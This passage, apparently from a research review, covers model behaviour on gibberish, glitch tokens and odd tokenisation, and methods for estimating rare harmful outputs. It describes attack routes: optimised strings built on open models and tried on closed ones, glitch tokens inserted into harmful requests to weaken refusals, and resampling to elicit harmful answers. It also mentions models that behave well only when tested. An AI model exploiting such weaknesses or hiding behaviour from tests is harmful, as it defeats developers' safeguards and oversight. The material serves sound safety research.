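| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |

The search used none of the models in the table. The shuffled words alone were often enough for the models to answer factual questions, so keywords explain a good part of the result. But the optimised strings worked much better than the shuffled ones, especially in mathematics, where it matters what each number refers to. The search had added information about how the words fit together, and unrelated models could use it.

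Duan and colleagues examined how one of the models processed the strings. Removing a word that came from the original passage usually affected the model's activations more than removing other tokens. As the model processed the question that followed, its activations for the string became more like those for the original passage. The question seems to help the model relate the words to one another, so a string may be intelligible in one context and not in another.

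They also fine-tuned models on optimised versions of mathematics problems. These models solved 32 per cent of new optimised problems, compared with 21 per cent for models fine-tuned on the readable versions. The strings must therefore have regularities that a model can learn. Some of these may come from the search, which could typically leave similar meaningless tokens that a model can learn to ignore.

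All the strings started as the passage's own words, so the paper's title overstates the results. The experiments are good evidence that models can recover meaning from badly damaged text, and that different models do so in similar ways, but they provide little evidence about the vast majority of token strings, which never had a meaning.

More recent work on newer models concerns prompts that are at least partly readable. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) examines whether irrelevant prompts can steer language models. Its instructions for writing such prompts specify a mixture of gibberish and English, and include a warning that a model will fail the task if the prompt is entirely gibberish. The warning is design advice rather than a measurement, but it fits the view that these strings need some readable content.

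*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tests whether prompts optimised automatically for solving chess puzzles transfer among current models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The prompts apparently contain guidance on the task rather than gibberish. They improved accuracy in 31 of 49 pairings with a model other than the one they were made for, and reduced it in 16. Even useful advice does not transfer reliably, so failure to transfer isn't a sign that a prompt's effect on its original model was arbitrary.

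When strings transfer between models, the shared structure helps attackers as well as researchers. These searches usually need access to a model's internal calculations, which users of closed models do not have. But Melamed and colleagues point out that an attacker can run the search on an open model and try the resulting strings on a closed one.

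## How models respond to rare tokens, noise and unusual text

A search for optimised prompts keeps only strings with a remarkable effect, so its results are a poor guide to how models respond to typical strange inputs. Researchers have also tested models on strange inputs that were not selected for their effect, including tokens almost absent from the training text and sensible questions in an unfamiliar form, and the responses range from erratic to fully competent.

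### Tokens that models could not repeat

In early 2023, two researchers sorted the token embeddings of several GPT models into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. The same few odd tokens kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it wrote "distribute". Such tokens soon became known as glitch tokens.

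They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and it repeated the vast majority. They gave the few thousand remaining tokens to ChatGPT in lists of fifty, and it could not reproduce 374 of them. About 241 of these were fragments of familiar words, which ChatGPT tended to complete, turning "ysics" into "physics". The other 133, or about one in 400 of the tokens in the vocabulary, led to much stranger responses.

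GPT-3 sometimes replied that it couldn't hear the user. It answered a request to repeat "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk", and spelt out other tokens as unrelated words. Some answers changed from run to run even when the software always picked the most probable token, probably because several tokens had almost equal probabilities and rounding errors decided between them. If the argument about missing data is right, all unfamiliar strings should produce this sort of behaviour.

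ChatGPT was more consistent, repeating " TheNitromeFan" as "182" in many separate runs. With some other tokens, it behaved as if the text had a gap and filled it from the context. Asked to repeat a line about a "Mechdragon" from New Orleans, it replaced "Mechdragon" with "person", and it repeated "2+5=ertodd" as "2+5=7". It also wrote "7" when the sum ended in "[blank]". This gap-filling fits Riché's conjecture that models ignore input they can extract nothing from, but the evidence comes from a handful of trials on a service that was changing from day to day.

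Glitch tokens can arise when developers build a tokeniser from different text than they use to train the model. A string gets its own token if it is frequent in the tokeniser's text, even if it is rare in the model's training text. Several glitch tokens are the usernames of people who had posted tens of thousands of comments in a Reddit forum devoted to counting upwards. The tokeniser's text apparently included those comments, but the model's training text probably left most of them out, so training hardly adjusted the usernames' embeddings.

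The claim that training determines behaviour only where there was data is almost literally true for glitch tokens. But most gibberish consists of ordinary tokens whose embeddings training has adjusted many times, so models' failures on glitch tokens are weak evidence about how they handle gibberish in general.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into five common pieces. GPT-4 handled the string without difficulty, though the string was presumably rare in its training data. The new vocabulary also had glitch tokens. A manual search through 2,000 of its last entries, which tend to be the rarest, found three that the models could not repeat: "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and "davidjl". GPT-4 mostly responded as if these tokens were not there. The models could repeat many programming terms, such as "edTextBox", but sometimes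 misspelt them when asked for the letters one by one, a task that, unlike copying, requires information about which letters a token contains.

Unlikely combinations of ordinary tokens can also cause errors, at least in a small model. GPT-2 failed to repeat a string built by always adding the least likely token that wasn't a known glitch token, but it correctly repeated a string of random letters that took up many more tokens. Both strings were new to it, so novelty doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4 correctly repeated similar invented strings, such as "blasphournemouth", when they were given on their own.

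### Detecting under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find under-trained tokens automatically. Many models store one table of vectors for reading tokens, called input embeddings, and another for predicting them. In these models, the prediction error changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the training text. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, so the embedding of an absent token shrinks towards zero. Without weight decay, it stays at its starting value, which is usually small. Either way, an unusually short embedding suggests the model has rarely or never seen the token.

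This test doesn't work for models such as GPT-2, which use one table for both purposes. Every training step changes all the vectors in that table, because the model must also learn to give low scores to tokens that don't come next. Tokens that never come next receive similar changes, so their vectors end up pointing in similar directions. Land and Bartolo therefore take the average vector u of some tokens that are known to be unused, and compute for each token i

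C_i = 1 − (E_i · u) / (‖E_i‖ ‖u‖),

where E_i is the token's vector. A value near zero means that the token's vector points the same way as those of the unused tokens.

They then tested the most suspicious two per cent of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would make the model very likely to output a normal token. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below one per cent for every prompt.

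A test of the method used OLMo v1.7, whose training data are public. The indicators computed from the model's weights closely tracked how often each token occurred in training, over ten orders of magnitude. Running the repetition test on 49,575 tokens found 191 failures, compared with 175 when only the most suspicious two per cent were tested. Anyone with access to a model's weights can therefore predict most of these failures.

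| Model | Origin of its tokeniser | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 | 0.1% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 | 0.4% |
| Pythia 6.7B | built on the Pile | 14 | 0.03% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | built on the Pile | 178 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's, extended | 556 | 0.4% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,450 | 1.6% |

Pythia and OLMo provide the clearest evidence about the cause. They use nearly the same tokeniser, built from the Pile. Pythia, which was also trained on the Pile, has 14 confirmed tokens, while OLMo, which was trained on different text, has 178. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL also share a tokeniser, but GPT-J has about three times as many confirmed tokens, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed for GPT-J but not for GPT-2.

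A single document can be enough to create such a token. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a family of open models for programming, to one file showing how long a variable name can be in Java. Swiss German words in the same vocabulary came from a list of answers to a word game.

The repetition test measures whether a model can output a token, which is an imperfect measure of whether it can process that token as input. A marker that appears only at the start of documents fails the test even though the model has processed it constantly. Other tokens pass but still cause odd behaviour in normal prompts. The counts are therefore approximate, but their link with training frequency shows that the method mostly identifies the intended tokens.

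Land and Bartolo could not inspect the weights of closed models, so they asked these models to repeat tokens that seemed likely to cause problems. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of them. GPT-4o had a new tokeniser with new problem tokens, including phrases from Chinese lottery advertisements. Claude 2.1 also mishandled some of the tokens tested, but the Claude 3 models, which probably used a different tokeniser, mishandled none.

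### Glitch tokens in newer models

Newer models still have glitch tokens, but their number depends heavily on the definition. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it out and count its characters, and labelled the token a glitch if the model failed any task. By this definition, between 12 and 20 per cent of the tokens in each vocabulary were glitches.

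This test is much looser than Land and Bartolo's. Tang and colleagues found 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, about forty times as many as Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has the same vocabulary. Between 15 and 29 per cent of the failing tokens failed only because the model miscounted their characters. Without these, at least 8 per cent of every vocabulary would still fail, because spelling is hard for models that read whole words as single units.

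Many of the failures are probably due more to the models' limited ability than to missing training data. Llama 3.1 70B had about 6,100 fewer glitch tokens than Llama 3.1 8B, although the two use the same tokeniser and presumably learned from much the same text. If missing training data were the only cause, the two models should fail on roughly the same tokens.

Tang and colleagues also report that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Their evidence is a bug report on OpenAI's user forum and a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The bug report describes an endless loop of repeated tokens, which can happen without a glitch token. The evidence for the problem is therefore much weaker in closed models than in open ones.

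Their attempt at a repair shows that the fault usually lies in the token itself rather than the text it spells. They left the models unchanged and replaced each glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spell the same text. Several such sequences usually exist, so their program tried the most promising ones on test prompts and kept the best. On average, this repaired 85 per cent of the glitch tokens and cut the share of the vocabulary that failed from 14.9 to 2.3 per cent.

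Splitting any word into shorter pieces makes it easier to spell, so a better spelling score doesn't prove that the original embedding was defective. But when Tang and colleagues counted only tokens that the models had failed to repeat, the replacements still fixed 82 per cent. The replacements also raised accuracy on inputs that contained glitch tokens from 45 to 68 per cent in more realistic tasks (answering questions about names, copying text and completing code). The models could evidently process much of this text correctly once it was split into familiar pieces.

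Glitch tokens can also affect safety. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model. Another model rated 23.4 per cent of the responses as unsafe, compared with 6.1 per cent after they replaced the glitch tokens with other tokens that spell the same text. Because the text was identical, the difference must come from how it was split into tokens. This is the clearest sign in these studies that badly learned inputs can weaken what post-training taught a model. It doesn't show that unfamiliar text in general has this effect, because the replacement token sequences were also unfamiliar, yet they led to fewer unsafe responses.

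### Random characters and empty prompts

If a model had no idea how to respond to noise, it might give every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, measured how far models are from this, using 31,200 generated texts from seven models. The measure, called entropic deviation, is

ED = 1 − H(p) / log V,

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token and log V is the largest value that entropy can have. ED is zero if all V tokens are equally likely and one if the model is certain of the next token. Hryszko averages it over the roughly 500 tokens of each generated text.

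Four of the seven models received both meaningful and meaningless prompts. The meaningful ones were passages from Wikipedia, news, fiction and computer code. The meaningless ones were empty strings, random characters, nonsense syllables, single words such as "The", and instructions to be random. The three transformers among the four models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, had an average ED of about 0.34 after meaningful prompts and 0.30 after meaningless ones. Random characters gave the lowest average of any kind of prompt, 0.27. Hryszko concludes that 87 to 93 per cent of the deviation is "intrinsic" to the learned weights (his abstract says 88 to 93).

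The basic finding that noise doesn't make output uniform is surely right, but the reported levels are hard to believe. Llama 3.3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so an ED of 0.34 means an average entropy of about 11 bits per token, equivalent to choosing among more than 2,000 equally likely tokens. By comparison, a model with a perplexity of 20 would have an ED of about 0.75.

The spread of the values is also suspicious. The transformers' ED had an average standard deviation of 0.44 within each text. A quantity that lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.34 cannot have a standard deviation above √(0.34 × 0.66), or 0.47. A standard deviation so close to this limit means that most of the values were near 0 or 1. If these values are right, the transformers put almost all the probability on one token about a third of the time and spread it almost evenly across all tokens the rest of the time.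 No model could write readable text that way, so the recorded probabilities may be wrong at many positions.

An error of this kind would also explain why temperature had almost no effect on the transformers. Temperature divides all the scores by a constant before the software converts them to probabilities. Equal scores remain equal after the division, and a token with a large enough lead still gets nearly all the probability. The fourth model, Mamba2, has a different architecture and much more plausible results. Its ED was about 0.67 after meaningful prompts and 0.62 after meaningless ones, and it fell sharply as the temperature rose.

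Even if the levels were correct, they wouldn't show that noise reveals special structure in the weights. Hryszko suggests comparing them with Zipf's law, under which the nth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/n, but doesn't make the comparison. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, Zipf's law gives an ED of 0.31. A model that fell back on a constant guess, predicting tokens by their overall frequency whatever the input, would therefore score about as high as the transformers did.

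Another problem with the "intrinsic" share is that, after the first few tokens, a model is mostly continuing its own text, not responding to the prompt. If it replies to nonsense syllables with a normal English sentence asking what the user meant, the remaining predictions will resemble those after any other prompt. A fairer test of noise would use only the first predicted token, or keep giving the model noise.

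ED also measures how confident a model is, not whether its responses are sensible. A model that was nearly certain of a different bizarre word after every random string would have an ED close to one. The results show that models don't respond to noise by choosing tokens uniformly at random. Cherepanova and Zou observed that chat models usually reply to random tokens by pointing out that the question makes no sense, which is better evidence of whether the responses are sensible.

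Many models are trained on documents that each begin with a special marker, so an otherwise empty prompt containing only this marker is a common input for them. If the software then always picks the most probable next token, the result tends to look like ordinary training text. Llama 3 8B, before post-training, produced a multiple-choice arithmetic question followed by the correct answer. Llama 2 produced a programmer's question about a checkbox on a web page, and a base model from Mistral began an article about the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Google's Gemma instead repeated its start marker endlessly, possibly because the downloaded copy was faulty.

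Very long repetition can also disrupt a model's output. In 2023, users asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever and found that it eventually switched to unrelated text.

### Ordinary text in unfamiliar pieces

Splitting a text into tokens differently from the tokeniser can make it unfamiliar to a model without changing its wording or meaning. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) compares the usual split with random splits and with single characters, using three post-trained models of similar size and a range of standard tests. The table shows the models' accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a short-answer test of general knowledge.

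| Model | MMLU: usual | MMLU: random | MMLU: characters | TriviaQA: usual | TriviaQA: random | TriviaQA: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 68.0% | 64.4% | 70.0% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% | 76.6% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.5% | 43.2% | 30.4% | 70.0% | 47.8% | 35.2% |

Qwen lost only about seven points on MMLU when text was split into characters, while OLMo fell close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. On an easier set of science questions, Qwen fell from 94.4 to 90.8 per cent and OLMo from 85.4 to 36.4. The effects differed this much even though the change to the input was of the same kind for all three models and presumably about equally foreign to their training.

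The table doesn't show why Qwen is so much more robust. Single characters occur as tokens in normal text, for example in initials and rare words, so all three models had trained embeddings for them. The models evidently differed in how well they had learned to combine these characters into words. The difference could come from the amount or variety of their training data. Some developers also deliberately vary how text is split into tokens during training, though nothing here shows that Qwen's did.

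Unfamiliar splits can cause even newer models to mishandle individual words. When Tang and colleagues removed the tokeniser rules that produce glitch tokens, some longer words lost their usual tokens as well. In Qwen3.8, for example, removing the rule for "rastructure" split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model then failed at least one of the three tasks with it. Between 6 and 10 per cent of previously normal tokens failed in the two models they tested this way. An unfamiliar split therefore often does some damage, but it seldom makes the text unintelligible to a capable model.

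### Invented languages and odd sentences

Researchers can also keep the input in plain English and ask for output unlike anything in the training data. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They described the rules of invented languages to several models without giving examples of correct output. The models were GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a Llama 3 model without post-training, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. Each model produced 50 responses to each set of rules.

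In one experiment, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw" and "jx". One version told the model that these were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. Another version gave the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. The rare pairs made up a median of 57 per cent of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's new-language stories and 0.2 per cent in its English ones, so seeing the list alone had little effect on what the model wrote. The Llama model hardly used the pairs in either case, which is not surprising because it was not trained to follow instructions.

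In a second experiment, the models had to write sentences in which an irrelevant verb with the ending "-qw" followed every main verb. This goes against a strong pattern in English, where verbs that occur together are usually related in meaning. When the instructions stressed that the extra verb should be unrelated to the first, the paired verbs became less similar in all the models, as the researchers had predicted.

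In the hardest tasks, the models had to translate between two invented systems with about 15 rules for words, tenses and word order. In one system, "-qw" marked the past tense, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. The same endings had different meanings in the other system, so a model that copied them would get the tense wrong. All the models' answers were closer to the correct one than random strings were, and Qwen3 sometimes matched it exactly when it wrote out its reasoning.

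A further version had about 17 rules and required output made mainly of digits and punctuation, with no characters in common with the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues scored the overlap between each response and the correct answer from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with written reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and zero for OLMo and Llama. The two extra rules are unlikely to explain such a large drop. More likely, the models did poorly because the task used digits and punctuation for purposes so different from their usual ones.

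To check whether the models could have seen the tasks before, the researchers searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. This is good evidence that the models were following the instructions rather than recalling examples. It counts against the strongest form of the claim about superficial patterns, but it doesn't show how the models represent the rules.

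In an exploratory analysis, the best predictor of a task's difficulty was whether the answer contained no ordinary English. Writing a story from rare letter pairs ranked as harder than the tasks with extra verbs, even though it has only one main rule. That ranking is doubtful, because even a perfect story could score well below 100 per cent if the count included overlapping pairs. The score was the share of letter pairs that came from the list, and joining two listed pairs creates a third where they meet. The contrast between the two translation tasks is more convincing, because their rules are similar and the researchers scored them in the same way.

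Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, took 200 grammatical but bizarre sentences from collections that linguists and computer scientists had assembled as examples of implausible or meaningless language. They asked two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, to describe a situation in which each sentence would make sense. People rated the sentences from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense), with and without these descriptions.

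The contexts raised the average rating from about 3.9 to 5.4. For example, both raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" the lowest score, but rated it 6 after reading the models' explanations. In Llama's version, flashes of lightning made the objects in a painting seem to run. The exact gain is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. They also saw each sentence first without its context and then with it, which may have encouraged them to raise their scores. Even so, finding a sensible reading for such a sentence requires some understanding of what its words could mean together.

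When Olsen and Padó asked the same models to rate the sentences directly, the models gave lower scores than people did. Llama's most common rating was 1. A model can therefore rate a sentence as nonsense when asked one question and produce a good interpretation of it when asked another. The sentence is the same in both cases, so how unusual it is cannot explain the difference.

### Improbable answers

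McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, showed that the probability of the correct answer affects a language model's accuracy even in tasks where it should make no difference. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another by a fixed rule. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, but GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. They attribute this to the models' original training, which rewards predicting likely text.

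A follow-up study in 2024 found that OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did much better but was still more accurate when the answer was probable. Zimmerman and colleagues see the same influence in their results, where models moved towards the requested output but seemed to be pulled back towards familiar forms. Qwen3 also did far better with written reasoning than without it on their hardest translation task. The models in both sets of experiments are now old, so the size of the effect in the strongest current systems is unknown.

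An input's novelty is a poor guide to whether a model will fail on it. GPT-3 could not repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", which it read as a single token, but GPT-4 split the same string into five tokens and could repeat it. Splitting a question into single characters barely affected Qwen2.5 but nearly disabled OLMo 2. Typos reduced performance only gradually on questions that the models were unlikely to have memorised.

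For single tokens, how much training an embedding has received is a much better predictor of the model's response, and anyone with the weights can estimate it. For longer inputs made of well-trained tokens, more useful predictors are how probable the correct answer is and whether the task gives familiar symbols new roles. The model also matters, often more than the kind of input.

These predictors concern accuracy and may not apply to refusals. A refusal is a highly probable response for a chat model, so the difficulty of producing improbable text doesn't explain why a model would fail to refuse. Tang and colleagues measured a rise in unsafe responses, which suggests that under-trained tokens can impair refusals as well as accuracy, but the experiments with unfamiliar splits and invented languages didn't include harmful requests.

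## Estimating how often rare inputs cause a given output

Researchers may be able to estimate how often a model gives harmful responses over many prompts, even if nobody can predict its response to a particular strange prompt. The simplest way is to draw prompts at random, run the model on them and count the harmful responses.

### Why testing by sampling runs out

Suppose a developer tests n random prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After a million tests without a failure, the bound is three in a million, which allows 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

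The bound holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. It does not cover an attacker who searches for failures, because the search may find strings that would almost never appear in the test.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a chat model that refuses forbidden requests almost every time but probably complies with one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of the prompts that cause failures, but a deployment that handles ten billion would receive about a hundred.

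Running each prompt only once can also hide failures. Because the software usually picks tokens at random, a prompt that gets a refusal on one run may get a harmful answer on another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open models. When the software always picked the most probable token, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 per cent of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

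Another model judged these responses. With so many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63 per cent of requests. The judge must have made fewer mistakes than that on Olmo's responses, since it flagged nothing for 82 per cent of the requests, but it may have been less accurate on other models' responses.

### Low probability estimation

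Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate probabilities that are too small to measure by sampling. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. Their formal version of the problem has a model M, a distribution D over inputs, and a property C of the output that is either true (1) or false (0). The task is to estimate

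Pr_{x∼D}[C(M(x)) = 1]

with far fewer runs of the model than it would take to observe the event.

The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a chosen target token t was the model's most probable next token. The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 tokens from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters, English words in random order and jumbled pieces of Python code. Most of these strings are gibberish, so the experiments also test whether a model's average behaviour on gibberish can be estimated.

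To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random strings from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs. Ordinary sampling would usually miss a given target in so few runs. The reference probabilities for the rarest targets are rough, because an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

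### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the rare event more common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of a string x, then

Pr_{x∼p}[M(x) = t] = E_{x∼q}[(p(x)/q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t]],

where E is an average and 1[M(x) = t] is one if the model outputs the target and zero otherwise.

Suppose the strings that produce the target have a total probability of 10⁻⁹ under p, and q makes each of them 10⁷ times more likely. About one in a hundred samples from q then produces the target. Each of these samples has a weight of 10⁻⁷, so the average over all samples is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹.

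Wu and Hilton constructed q in two ways. The first method uses gradients to estimate how much each token at each position raises the target's score, then makes the helpful tokens more likely. It treats positions separately, so it can miss effects that depend on a combination of tokens. The second method takes a random walk through strings. At each step it proposes replacing one token, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that keeps the walk mostly among strings that give the target a high score. They adapted this method from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

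Both methods need to find strings that produce the target. If they find none, the estimate is zero, even if such strings are common in parts of the space that the search missed.

### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation estimates how the model's activations are distributed and calculates how often they would lead to the target output. It doesn't need to find any string that produces that output. Wu and Hilton's main version works as follows.

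1. Run the model on n random strings and record the last activation for each, just before the model converts it into scores for the vocabulary.
2. Shift and rescale the activations so that they have an average of zero and the same spread in every direction, with no correlation between directions.
3. Find the shortest vector in this rescaled space that would make the target the top token, and take its direction.
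4. Split each activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and calculate the share of these combinations that would make the target the top token.

With 65,536 recorded activations, the last step gives 4.3 billion artificial ones without running the model again. In the best case, where a and b contribute equally to producing the target, an event of probability p requires about 1/√p runs instead of 1/p. For a probability of 10⁻⁸, this is about 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

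The method assumes that a and b are independent, but the rescaling only ensures that they are uncorrelated. For example, a large a might tend to occur with a b that has an unusually large component, positive or negative, along some direction. Wu and Hilton found that many more runs improved the estimates only up to a point, and the estimates were still worse than those from importance sampling. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

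### How accurate the estimates were

The table gives each method's typical error as a factor, calculated from the average squared errors in the logarithm that Wu and Hilton report. A factor of 5 means estimates were typically about five times too high or too low. The simple extrapolation fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The best constant guess stands in for ordinary sampling, which would almost always return zero.

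| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Simple extrapolation | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Main activation extrapolation | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation on average, and both were better than ordinary sampling. The random walk did best on the largest model, perhaps because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

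These figures overstate the accuracy of all the methods. Many raw estimates were zero, which the researchers' error measures can't handle, so they adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the reference probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that those references wouldn't be available in practice. They repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions with a measure that accepts zeros. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest targets, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, especially for those targets.

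Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that breaks a very rare event into a series of less rare ones. A probability of 10⁻⁸, for example, is the product of eight steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The method starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it was more accurate than activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate, which a safety auditor might reasonably prefer.

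### Reducing the estimated probability by training

Wu and Hilton also want to use such estimates in training. If an estimate depends smoothly on a model's weights, gradient descent can lower it by adjusting the weights. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. They therefore describe minimising an estimated probability as a generalisation of adversarial training. With activation extrapolation, the same procedure might reduce failures that no search can find an example of.

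ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* illustrates the difference with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. The paper adds that latent adversarial training has a similar advantage, because it searches for harmful changes to activations instead of harmful inputs.

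This use of activation extrapolation is still an idea, and it depends on an accurate estimate. If the estimate is poor, training could lower it without making failures less likely, for example by changing how a and b are related. Schwarzer and Niekum similarly warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk.

Wu and Hilton hope that these methods could eventually detect a model that behaves well only when it appears to be under test. For that, the input distribution would have to give every possible deployment input some probability. But a uniform distribution over 20-token strings would give one secret password of that length a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. Even at the best-case rate of 1/√p, detecting it would take about 10⁴⁷ runs. A useful distribution would therefore have to concentrate on plausible triggers, which requires some idea of what they are.

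Wu and Hilton acknowledge two main limits to their experiments. The tokens in each input were independent, unlike those in real text. The outputs were single tokens, which a developer could simply block, whereas the outputs that matter for safety are long responses or sequences of actions.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops a related approach for networks made only of feed-forward layers. The method estimates the distribution of activations layer by layer instead of sampling inputs. Parulekar and Liu report that it can beat sampling on some rare events, but the networks have random weights, so the results don't show that it would work on a trained language model.

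### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

In other recent work, Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of tokens leads to a harmful response. They use importance sampling, steering the model's activations to make harmful responses more common, then weighting each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

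Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them more often. The training keeps the copy close enough to the original that correcting for the difference between them remains stable. They tested GPT-2 and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95 per cent of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

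Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than training a second one. Their method periodically shifts sampling towards partial responses whose activations suggest that the rare event is more likely. They report that it is more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks.

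### Forecasting the riskiest prompts in a deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of prompts to forecast the risk from a much larger number. For each prompt they calculate an elicitation probability p, the probability that the model's response shows a given behaviour. Two prompts can have different values of p even if neither produces the behaviour during testing.

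They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, they fit the line

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

to these ten points. Extending the line to S = 1/n gives the score that about one prompt in n should exceed, which is their forecast for the riskiest of n prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions.

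For example, suppose one prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in a thousand has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1.7 per cent, although every prompt in the test was far below that.

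The first experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers tested two Claude models from 2024 and their versions from before post-training. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

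The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the other 28 per cent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

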